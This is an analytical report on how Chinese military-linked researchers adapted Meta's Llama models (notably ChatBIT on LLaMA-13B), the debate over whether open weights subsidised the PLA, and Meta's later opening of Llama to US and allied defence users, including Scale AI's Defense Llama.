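# Chinese Military-Linked Research Built on Meta's Llama Models

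## What was reported in November 2024, and the terms needed to follow it

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, makes the models and lets people download them and run them on their own machines. On 1 November 2024 the news agency Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, each reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, had adapted Llama models for military work. The best-known result was ChatBIT, a chatbot that answers questions on military subjects.

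China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can also use language models from Chinese companies and universities. The episode therefore raises the question of what a free American model adds for a state that has capable models of its own. Some early coverage also misidentified which Llama model the researchers had used.

### The two reports

The Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, by Pomfret and Pang, drew on academic papers. A later version, carried by the Pakistani business outlet Profit, puts the number of papers at three. The main paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), described ChatBIT, a model for answering questions about open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from publicly available material such as news and websites. The paper appeared in a journal of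 China's National University of Defense Technology.

Three of the six authors, including the first, gave the Beijing Institute of Technology as their address, and a fourth gave Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the PLA's leading research body: the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The journal's record lists only one source of funding, a grant from Beijing's natural science foundation. Work of this kind can fairly be called "military-linked", a term that covers research by authors at PLA bodies, state arms makers, or universities working with them, whether or not soldiers ever used the result.

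The second paper in the Reuters story came from two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker that the United States has designated as tied to the PLA. They used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy radar from the air. A third paper was about using Llama to help police officers work through large amounts of data.

The Jamestown report, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), is broader. Cheung cited ten Chinese-language papers and articles, though several are about military AI in general rather than Llama. Besides ChatBIT, the AVIC work and the policing research, Cheung described a conference paper in which staff at an institute under the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in computerised exercises.

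The two accounts are not independent. Pomfret and Pang quote Cheung as the outside expert on the importance of the find, and both reports rest mainly on the same ChatBIT paper. Reuters dated the paper to June 2024, while Cheung's footnote gives March. The difference may arise because the journal's record lists the paper under issue 3 of that year, which would fall in March for a monthly journal and around June for one published every two months.

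Neither report established that anything had entered service. Pomfret and Pang noted that the ChatBIT researchers had not specified whether the model was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or computing power. China's Defence Ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not reply to questions. Cheung wrote of successful "demonstrations" and relayed the AMS researchers' view that the model they had built was ready for use in military question-answering. In one section heading, Cheung described Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare, but the text beneath it covers only police techniques under study in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, and a simulation at AVIC. The public evidence from November 2024 is a set of research papers, which doesn't settle whether such a system was in service, because an army using one would have had little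 reason to publish the fact.

### Open weights, base models and fine-tuning

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine which word the model predicts next. Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions are good. LLaMA-13B, the most important model for this report, has 13 billion of them. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the file. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, are available to the public only through an app or a programming interface, and their developers keep the files.

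Most news coverage calls Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative rejected that label in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, because Meta's licence restricts some commercial users and prohibits certain uses, which an open-source licence may not do. The term "open weights" avoids this dispute.

Training usually happens in two stages, and nearly all of the expense falls in the first. The developer first trains a base model on a huge amount of general text. This model has picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it has not been trained for a particular task. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 took 368,640 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, or about fifteen days of non-stop work for a thousand chips. It added that, because the weights were public, other companies would not have to bear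 this cost again.

The second stage is fine-tuning, which means training the finished base model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The ChatBIT team used about 100,000 dialogue records, far less text than the trillion tokens (pieces of words) used to train LLaMA-13B. Fine-tuning on so little data can work because the model already handles language. The new examples mainly shift its vocabulary, style of answer and some of its knowledge towards the chosen field.

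Among the ways to make fine-tuning cheaper still, Cheung singles out low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, citing the ChatBIT paper. Each layer of a model contains large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a grid $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two thin grids, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$; the adapted layer then uses $W + BA$. A typical square grid in LLaMA-13B measures 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26 million numbers. If the thin grids are 8 numbers wide, a common choice, they hold 81,920 numbers together, roughly 0.3 per cent as many, which a university group can afford to train.

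Meta cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. The first Llama licence lets Meta end a user's rights at any time by giving notice, but notice doesn't delete the user's copy of the file or prevent further copying. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed Meta on this point in a June 2023 letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). They wrote that open models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". A company that keeps its model closed can still patch it or cut off a customer.

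The file also works without any link to its maker. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter model could answer queries on a single V100, an Nvidia processor. An army can therefore install such a model on a network with no outside connection, where no foreign company sees the questions. Other militaries want this too. *你的專屬 AI 參謀* ("Your Own AI Staff Officer") describes a wargaming aid that Hsieh, at a defence research institute in Taiwan, built on an open model for offline use. Hsieh reasoned that cloud-based models risk leaking sensitive material, such as draft courses of action, and that the safety filters on some models block subjects a military analyst has to discuss.

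### The Llama releases and their terms

Meta announced the first generation, which it spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered it under a non-commercial research licence and granted access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. On 3 March, as Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, after which anyone could get the weights without asking Meta.

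Later discussion of ChatBIT rarely mentions the terms of that first release. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed people to copy and adapt the model only for non-commercial research. It also prohibited using the model, or anything derived from it, for a list of purposes that included nuclear technology, surveillance (including research on surveillance) and, without qualification, "military purposes". A person accepted the terms by clicking a button or simply by using the software, so the terms also applied to people who used leaked copies. The licence was non-transferable, so someone who shared a copy could not pass on the right to use it.

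Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023 (Meta, *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, 2023), and this time businesses could use the model as well as researchers. But companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to seek a separate licence, and, as Fortune (2023) noted, nobody could use Llama 2 to improve other large language models. The licence also incorporated by reference Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids activities that risk death or bodily harm, including "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

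By 2024 Llama was in its third generation. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the military ban word for word. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and Llama 3.2 on 25 September, five weeks before the two reports. Meta thus released all three generations under a ban on military use that made no exception for the American armed forces.

### The Llama version behind ChatBIT

The early Reuters text says that ChatBIT's makers used "Llama 2 13B" and that Meta released the model in February 2023. Llama 2 did not come out until July, so either the model name or the date is wrong. Later versions changed the wording. The Japan Times (2024), a day later, had "an earlier Llama 2 13B" with no date, and the version in Profit has "an earlier Llama 13B". Other outlets had already picked up the first wording, including GZERO Media, which also dated Llama 2 to February 2023.

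Cheung also confuses the two generations of Llama, but in a different way. The Jamestown report describes the base model as a 13-billion-parameter model "based on Llama 2", but says it was trained on one trillion tokens and traces it to Meta's research paper of February 2023. The figures that Touvron and colleagues published for both models show that those details belong to the first generation.

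| | LLaMA-13B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 February 2023 | 18 July 2023 |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Longest input | about 2,000 tokens | about 4,000 tokens |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 46.9 | 54.8 |
| Terms | Non-commercial research only; military purposes barred | Research and commercial use; acceptable use policy bars military use |

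The best evidence for which Llama generation ChatBIT was built on is the ChatBIT paper itself. In both the Chinese and English abstracts, Zhang and colleagues name the base model as LLaMA-13B, with the first generation's spelling and no version number. They also compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, an American chatbot from March 2023, which must have been built on the first generation because no other existed then. This is only suggestive, but it would be natural to test a new model against a rival with the same base. Zhang and colleagues could have written "LLaMA-13B" loosely and meant Llama 2, but the name, the date and the token count together make the first generation much more likely.

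ChatBIT therefore fell under the first licence, not the acceptable use policy that nearly everyone cited. When Reuters asked for comment, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, called any PLA use of its models "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The prohibited uses that Reuters quoted also come from that later policy. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, discussed ChatBIT using the Llama 3 version of the policy, which came a generation later still.

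Even with this correction, the researchers were in breach on a plain reading of the first licence. It allowed non-commercial research, which could include a journal article, but it barred military purposes even in research, and the abstract describes a model "specifically optimized for dialogue and question answering tasks in the military field". The AVIC and NORINCO teams worked with Llama 2, so the acceptable use policy applies to them. Neither report explains whether the ChatBIT team got its copy by applying to Meta or from the leak.

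The version also matters for judging the technology. LLaMA-13B was the second-smallest model of its generation and was twenty months old when the reports came out. Meta had trained it mostly on English text. The Wikipedia portion covered twenty languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic script, so it did not include Chinese.

### Marginal value

How much Llama helped the Chinese military depends on what it is compared with. A model's marginal value is what a user gains from it over the best alternative available to them at the time. For example, if someone takes a taxi to the station when a bus would have got them there ten minutes later, the taxi's marginal value is the ten minutes saved, even though it carried them the whole way.

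The gain from a language model can be in capability (better answers), money (less spent on computing and staff) or time (a working system sooner), and a model can provide one of these without the others. A free model no better than its rivals may still save a team months if the tools and instructions for adapting it are more mature. A more capable model may be of little benefit to a team whose task is easy.

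How much Llama helped the ChatBIT researchers depends on what they would have used instead. If the alternative was training a similar base model from scratch, downloading LLaMA-13B would have saved them computing on the scale of Meta's, hundreds of thousands of chip-hours if Llama 2 is any guide. If an equally good Chinese model was free to download at the time, Llama would have saved them almost no computing, and its advantage would have been limited to whatever it did better or made easier. A stronger closed model from an American company hardly counts as an alternative here, since intelligence staff would have had to send their questions to a foreign firm's servers.

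The comparison also has to be limited to Chinese models that were available when the team chose its base model, since later ones have no bearing on what that choice was worth. The abstract does not say when the team chose, but it was somewhere between LLaMA's release in February 2023 and the paper's publication in the first half of 2024.

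## Two readings: a tool given to a rival military, or an outdated model of no importance

After the reports of November 2024, some argued that Meta had given a rival's military something useful for free. Others, including Meta, argued that the model was too old to matter and that China had plenty of its own. The Pentagon took neither side. Its spokesman John Supple told Pomfret and Pang that open models had benefits and drawbacks, and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities.

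### The subsidy argument

Cheung made this argument most fully, writing that Llama had become a "preferred model" for military and security work in China. In the Reuters story, Cheung called the papers the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were "systematically" trying to exploit open models. The range of the work supports that word, since separate teams had tried Llama for intelligence questions, radar jamming, simulated troops and policing.

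Cheung also said that a small model might suit an army, because PLA experts want "lightweight" models that can run near the front line on modest hardware without relying on a distant server. One way to make a model lighter is quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Only a user who has the weights can do this. If a lightweight model is the aim, a low ranking among the world's best models matters less.

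The licence, meanwhile, had stopped nobody. Cheung called such terms "paper tigers" and blamed a "trust-based approach" to releasing technology. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Researchers at PLA institutes and state arms makers adapted Llama for several kinds of military work.
2. Meta's terms forbade this but did not prevent it, and Meta could not take the weights back.
3. Llama gave these researchers something they would otherwise have had to pay for, wait for or do without.
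4. A company whose free product saves a rival's military money, time or effort is subsidising that military.
5. So Meta subsidised the PLA by releasing Llama on trust, and such releases need more oversight than a licence provides.

The papers support the first two steps well, although Meta did not release the first Llama purely on trust, since it vetted applicants until the weights leaked. The argument depends most on the third step, which Cheung largely assumes. "Preferred" implies a comparison, but the Jamestown report does not count the military projects that used Chinese models or name a civilian Chinese model that the teams could have used instead. It also includes complaints from Chinese researchers that Llama's training text was too general for military subjects and contained too little Chinese, which would be odd if Llama were clearly better than every model available in China. Four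 projects at different institutions are evidence that Llama was popular, which is weaker than evidence of a programme.

In *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (RSIS, 2025), Annemarie Mugisa Acen argued that the worry extends beyond China, because any armed force can modify an open model once it is released, and governments have barely discussed how to regulate this. Acen noted that the US Department of Defense had explored similar uses and that security analysts in Asia had warned about non-state groups. The subsidy argument is probably strongest for those groups. A militia has no AI companies of its own, so it could gain a lot from a free model, while by the same reasoning China should be among the places that gain least.

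Neither Cheung nor Acen asked Meta to stop publishing weights. Cheung wanted "balanced oversight" but did not say what that would involve. Acen proposed shared rules worked out at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, early warning of suspicious military uses, voluntary openness about state projects, and technical safeguards. The safeguards probably would not have helped here. Acen's example is Llama Guard, a Meta program that checks a model's output for harmful content, but an army running Llama on its own machines can leave it out. Acen's other example, the open model BLOOM, came with usage restrictions, but Llama's own usage restrictions had just failed.

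### The response in Congress

In a press release of 8 November (*Moolenaar*, 2024), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, accused the Chinese Communist Party of "co-opting American AI to fuel its military agenda". He said the Jamestown report called for a "critical reassessment" of how the United States protects its technology. Moolenaar's release described ChatBIT as already providing the PLA with real-time intelligence, which neither Reuters nor Jamestown had established.

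Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was already backing the ENFORCE Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear authority to control exports of AI systems. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, McCaul responded to the Reuters story by calling the bill necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". Just Security warned that the bill could in effect ban American developers from releasing open weights. But in May 2024, when the committee approved it by 43 votes to 3, McCaul said that it allowed controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). If so, the bill would not have covered Llama, and ChatBIT was not a reason to pass it.

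Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had raised the issue before ChatBIT appeared in print. In a 2023 letter published by Hawley's office, they argued that developers can update and control centralised models more effectively than open ones. On 1 April 2025, they and Senator Ron Johnson wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025). They demanded extensive information about Meta's dealings with China, including all its records on the use of Llama by the PLA, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek or any arm of the Communist Party.

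Eight days later Sarah Wynn-Williams (2025), a former director of public policy at Facebook, testified before a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chaired. She said that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies starting in 2015, and that one could draw "a straight line" from those briefings to the military use of Llama. Her accusation that Meta had actively helped was far more serious than Cheung's accusation of carelessness.

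The evidence for it is thin in Llama's case. Wynn-Williams left the company in 2017, about five years before Llama came out. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records that when Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether Meta was currently giving the Chinese government AI technology, she answered that Chinese researchers' use of Llama had been "well reported", so on this point she was relying on the press. The ChatBIT team could also download the model in 2023 or 2024 without any briefing from 2015. The Hill's *Whistleblower tells senators that Meta undermined US security, interests* (2025) reported that Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality".

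Still, the accusation persisted after the hearing. Hawley hoped it would add urgency to his bill banning exports of AI technology to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025). The Daily Signal's *Hawley Investigates Meta's Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties* (2026) reported that he was still demanding answers from Meta in July 2026.

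### The irrelevance argument

Meta told Reuters, in a reply carried by TRT World, that the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" version of Llama was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Meta spokesman Andy Stone added on X that Chinese companies were releasing open models "as fast, or faster, than US ones", as quoted by The Hill. Stone's point supports Meta's argument better than the investment figure does, because a free Chinese model would have been a direct substitute for Llama, while a national investment total does not show what six researchers could download when they started work.

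Some analysts outside Meta reached a similar conclusion. Kyle Miller, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described ChatBIT as "a simple Q and A bot". Mobile World Live quoted Miller as seeing no sign that it would be very useful to a military, especially compared with newer Chinese models that outperformed LLaMA-13B. Just Security also said that the use of such an old model was no threat, and noted that some Chinese models ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models. An opinion piece in The Hill likened the alarm to fearing that China's army might find a use for Windows XP, and noted that Llama 2 ranked 98th on Chatbot Arena and the 13-billion-parameter Llama ranked 155th.

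These comparisons are flawed because they set Llama against the Chinese models of late 2024, well after the ChatBIT team had picked its base model. LLaMA-13B may have looked outdated to Meta in November 2024 but been a sensible choice when the researchers made it. Meta's word "single" is also wrong. The Reuters story that Meta was answering described AVIC's work with Llama 2 as well, and Cheung reproduced a diagram from the NORINCO paper showing the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the largest in that generation.

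Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that the 100,000 dialogue records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens behind most models, which made her question what new capabilities the researchers had achieved. Taken literally, the comparison confuses fine-tuning with training a base model. Still, a dataset that small was unlikely to make LLaMA-13B much more capable, so ChatBIT was probably only about as good as its base model.

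Pineau's remark about the size of the dataset is a reason to think ChatBIT was weak, but it helps Meta less than it might appear to. If the Chinese team added little, nearly everything ChatBIT could do came from Llama. The size of the dataset has no bearing on whether another model could have supplied the same abilities.

William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar". He told Pomfret and Pang that the best Chinese and American AI scientists work together too much for that. The reporters added a 2023 CSET count of 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general artificial intelligence. Joint research can teach a Chinese laboratory how to train a model, but it doesn't provide the finished weights, as Meta's release did. Hannas also did not call the Llama projects unimportant, and someone could agree that China can't be excluded and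 still regret what it took.

Zuckerberg had an answer on the weights themselves. In a blog post of July 2024, which the South China Morning Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI* quoted, he wrote that closing models to keep China out "will not work", since America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model can fit on a thumb drive. Closing them would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage, he added. With these pieces in place, the irrelevance argument runs:

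1. ChatBIT was a small project on an old model, and nothing published shows that it was of much use to an army.
2. Chinese developers had open models of their own that were as good or better, and the money to make more.
3. Without Llama, the researchers would have built much the same thing on one of those.
4. Keeping American weights closed would not have kept China out, because scientists share know-how and spies can steal files.
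5. So Llama made no important difference to China's military, and the episode is no reason to restrict open weights.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) accepted roughly the first half of this argument and rejected its conclusion. The think tank was not very worried about the Llama projects, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most tests, but it was worried about Meta's plan to keep releasing stronger models. If an American company published one well ahead of anything in China, China would have no substitute of its own and could use the release to catch up "overnight". This seems logically right, because Step 2 is a claim about particular models at a particular time and can't support a general rule about open weights.

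The foundation expected American limits on chip exports to widen the gap between the two countries' best models, a forecast that has held up less well. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese company, as uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

### Meta's stake in the outcome

Meta had commercial reasons to play the story down. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models and would lose business by giving them away. Meta earns its money elsewhere, and Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta was also lobbying against the ENFORCE Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and admitting that Llama had really helped the PLA would have strengthened the case for the bill.

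Meta could also cite Chinese competition as a reason for Washington to favor open American models. Its reply to Reuters urged the United States to embrace open innovation. Zuckerberg was still making the case in August 2026, when, according to Fortune, Meta announced plans to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

Meta's word should therefore count for little without evidence, and Meta did not say which Chinese models the ChatBIT team could have used. The irrelevance argument could still be right, and Miller, who does not work for Meta, made much of it too.

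Meta also called the PLA's use of its models unauthorised. This is consistent with the irrelevance argument, because unauthorised use can still have little effect. But if that argument is right, Meta's ban on Chinese military use protected very little.

### The counterfactual and the five questions

Cheung and Meta could agree on every reported fact: who adapted Llama and for what purpose, that Meta's terms prohibited it, and that no public evidence shows the adapted models have been deployed.

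The two readings differ on what would have happened if Meta had never released the weights. According to the subsidy argument, the ChatBIT team would have had to train a base model at great expense, accept a worse one, or give up, whereas the irrelevance argument holds that it would have downloaded a Chinese model and written nearly the same paper. Both arguments are about a project that never took place, so what the team did with Llama cannot settle the disagreement, but the answers to five other questions can settle it at least in part.

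| Question | Answer that counts against the subsidy argument | Answer that counts against the irrelevance argument |
|---|---|---|
| What did the Llama projects achieve? | Small demonstrations of little military use | Tools that did military work well |
| Did substitutes exist when the teams chose? | Yes, a Chinese model about as good was free to download | No, or the Chinese models were clearly worse for the task |
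| What did the PLA choose later? | Chinese models | Llama, even with good Chinese models to hand |
| Did Llama help China build its own models? | No, Chinese developers would have got as far without it | Yes, they relied on its weights or its published design |
| Would closing the weights have denied China anything? | No, China would have had equivalents as soon, by its own work or by theft | Yes, it would have cost the PLA real time, money or quality |

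Poor results would seriously weaken the subsidy argument, because a free model provides little benefit if the system built on it doesn't work. Good results would weaken the irrelevance argument only slightly, since a Chinese model might have produced them too. For ChatBIT itself, the most important question is whether substitutes existed. The PLA's later choices can show whether it came to depend on Llama, but a preference for Chinese models in 2025 does not prove that good ones were available in 2023.

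Meta's defenders need to show that the team could have switched to a Chinese model that was both good enough and reasonably independent of Llama. If the developer of an excellent Chinese model had started from Llama, that model might not have existed without Meta's work.

Meta restricted access to LLaMA-13B, but somebody leaked it within about a week, which complicates the argument for closing the weights. A policy that denied China the model would have had to keep the weights inside Meta. It would also have had to cover developers beyond American control that publish their own weights, such as Mistral in France.

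## Meta opens Llama to United States defence use

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and the companies that supply them, could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen of these companies, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the consultancies Booz Allen and Deloitte, and the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

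According to NDTV, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could also use the models. The list covered every US partner in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance but did not include Israel.

Clegg described projects at three of the contractors. Oracle was building a tool that summarises aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can find faults faster. Lockheed Martin had added Llama to its in-house AI platform for writing code, analysing data and routine business work. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, was fine-tuning Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Scale AI's project is the closest American counterpart to ChatBIT.

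### An exception outside the written policy

Clegg's post did not mention that Llama's terms prohibited military use. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*, reprinted from The New York Times, called the move an exception to the acceptable use policy. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) likewise said Meta had "granted approval" to more than a dozen agencies and contractors.

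Meta made this exception without changing its acceptable use policy. In August 2026, the Llama 3 version on Meta's website still banned military use by anyone. It also banned work on anything covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on arms exports, which would rule out much of Lockheed Martin's business. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates Meta's policy, as the Llama 2 licence did, so a defence contractor needs separate permission from Meta to do what the published terms forbid. The Llama 3 policy does not list who has that permission.

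### Whether ChatBIT prompted the announcement

Much of the work behind the announcement had started before the Reuters report, though the timing made it look like a response. On Meta's earnings call of 30 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that the company was working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q3 2024 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2024). This remark alone doesn't show that the announcement was unrelated to the report, because reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish, and Meta may already have known what Reuters was working on.

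The contractors' own accounts are better evidence. Lockheed Martin (2024) reported on 4 November that more than 40,000 of its employees were already using LMText Navigator, a document-analysis tool. Its engineers had built Llama into the tool, but the company did not say when they had added it. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that Scale AI had spent the past year making Defense Llama, its military version of Llama 3, and that some people in the military's combatant commands already had it on classified networks. Llama 3 only came out in April 2024, so the year must include some earlier work, but even the six months after its release are much longer than the weekend between the Reuters story and Meta's post.

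Other AI companies were also moving towards defence work. OpenAI announced its first limited ChatGPT Enterprise partnership with the Defense Department on the same day as Meta's announcement, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported that Anthropic was opening its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. In October the White House had told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI more urgently. Meta would have had good reason to make a defence announcement that autumn even without the publicity about ChatBIT.

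Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, judged that Meta could not have arranged so many partnerships in a couple of days, but that it was clearly motivated in part by the sort of reaction that followed the Reuters story. This seems about right. The programme came first, and the controversy probably influenced how Meta presented it.

If Scale AI was adapting Llama for combat planning before 4 November, that is also awkward for Meta, because its published terms still banned military use, as they had when the ChatBIT team adapted Llama. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) credits "a collaboration among Meta, Scale AI, and defense experts", so Meta presumably consented. But Meta announced the exception only after telling Reuters that military use by the PLA broke its policy.

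### Clegg's argument for an American standard

Clegg argued that as open models improve and spread, the world will probably settle on an open standard for AI, as it did with Linux and Android. He expected this standard to become part of infrastructure, manufacturing and finance, and to emerge "whether the United States engages or not". China is investing heavily in its own open models, so Clegg wanted American ones to prevail, and thought responsible use by the US government would help.

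He also defended the military use, writing that countries that use AI for national security have a duty to do so ethically and in line with international law. He added that the United States and many of its allies have committed to such principles in a political declaration on military AI.

Clegg's hope for a global standard is hard to reconcile with a ban on Chinese military use. Linux and Android spread because almost anyone could build on them, including people in China. If Llama had become equally common, Chinese institutes would have built on it too, so projects like ChatBIT are a predictable result of the success Clegg wanted. A standard could give the United States influence over how people build AI systems and more developers to improve American models, but not exclusive use of those models.

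Meta also had a commercial interest in Llama's wide adoption. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that the more widely people adopted Llama, the more its improvements in quality and efficiency would flow back to Meta's products. He described Llama as already "quickly becoming a standard across the industry" (Meta, 2024). Meta would have wanted Llama to become the standard even without a Chinese competitor, though this doesn't make Clegg wrong about China.

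Meyer also said that the conditions in Llama's licence could count against it if lawmakers treated AI like encryption software. Open-source encryption software can breach US export rules unless its makers publish it without restrictions on further distribution.

Clegg's defence of military use is stronger as an ethical argument than as a security policy. A company can reasonably help an army that accepts legal limits and refuse one that it doesn't trust. But the declaration he cited is not legally binding, and it has no effect on who can run a model that is already public.

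### The same weights on both sides

The PLA can download the same Llama weights as the Pentagon. Meta's decision therefore removed a disadvantage that its own terms had imposed on American forces, but it could not give them a lead. Any lead has to come from the data, computing power, integration with other military systems, and technical support that each side adds.

Dan Tadross, who runs Scale AI's federal business and is a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that commercial models often refused to answer officers' questions about warfare. An officer running an exercise might get the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution". To train Defense Llama, Tadross's team first used supervised fine-tuning on material that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy.

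The team then adjusted the tone through reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences about its answers. Scale AI based many of its examples on the US intelligence agencies' existing style guides for written reports. In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, another commercial model returned a refusal when asked to describe Iran's tactics against coalition forces, while Defense Llama produced several paragraphs about missiles, cyber operations and armed groups.

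These methods are well known, and the PLA has its own doctrine, analysts and report-writing conventions. The ChatBIT team had fine-tuned its model on military dialogues before Scale AI launched Defense Llama. An army with better data will get a better model, even if both armies start from a Chinese one.

The United States probably has a clearer advantage in the other three areas. Clegg wrote that Amazon and Microsoft were hosting Llama on secure cloud systems for sensitive data, and that IBM was bringing it to national security agencies' own data centres. Defense Llama runs inside Donovan, Scale AI's platform for government users, and Scale AI offers to connect it to command-and-control systems. PLA researchers cannot buy these services or ask Meta's engineers for help.

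Llama is free to download, and companies make their money from such services. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reported that Scale AI had signed a Defense Department deal worth up to $100 million, after an earlier $99 million deal with the Army. These deals cover Scale AI's work in general and may not involve Llama. Droege, the company's chief executive, called it "preposterous" to think that a business could just drop in a model and get fast results.

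None of these American advantages depends on Meta publishing its weights, since OpenAI and Anthropic can support the Pentagon just as closely with closed models. Open weights do let an army keep secret data on its own machines, an advantage Joel Kaplan stressed in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). But the PLA gets this benefit too, and may gain more from it because, unlike the Pentagon, it can't buy closed American models for its own systems.

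### Who obeyed the ban

Before the exception, Meta's ban on military use mainly restrained organisations that Meta had no wish to stop. Lockheed Martin has lawyers, assets in the United States and government customers who expect it to respect contracts, so building a product on Llama in breach of the licence would have been reckless. A PLA institute faces no comparable risk, because Meta has little prospect of winning damages from it and has no account to close.

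Meta asks people to report violations of its policy by email, but such reports are unlikely to uncover work on a closed military network. Other developers were not obviously better at enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

The exception let American contractors use Llama for defence work, but Meta did not announce the same access for Germany and Japan until September 2025, more than a year after AMS researchers had published a paper on their own adaptation. In the meantime, German contractors that obeyed the licence were at a disadvantage to Chinese contractors that ignored it.

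The ban still allowed Meta to say truthfully that it had not authorised the PLA's work, and it might deter a Chinese company that does business abroad.

### Objections to Defense Llama

The most detailed criticism came from The Intercept (2024), which showed Scale AI's advertisement for Defense Llama to experts on munitions and targeting. In the advertisement, a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B jet could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The chatbot suggests three, weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds.

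The experts thought the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb-disposal technician, found technical errors in it, including a reference to a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States doesn't have. He added that nobody could give good advice knowing only that the building was concrete. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said no American targeting unit was using a language model like this to choose weapons, and that anyone who suggested it would be "laughed out of the room".

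Scale AI replied that the picture was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions, and that it was "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the real product. It later added the caption "for demo purposes only". DefenseScoop's demonstration partly supports this reply. When asked a similar question, Defense Llama listed things to consider, such as the hardness of the target and its distance from civilian buildings, which are details of the kind the advertisement had left out.

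But even a better demonstration is no substitute for test results, and Scale AI's launch announcement contains none. The Intercept also noted that the Pentagon's AI office had chosen Scale AI earlier in 2024 to develop ways of testing language models for military planning. That gave Scale AI an obvious conflict of interest, since it also had a military model to sell.

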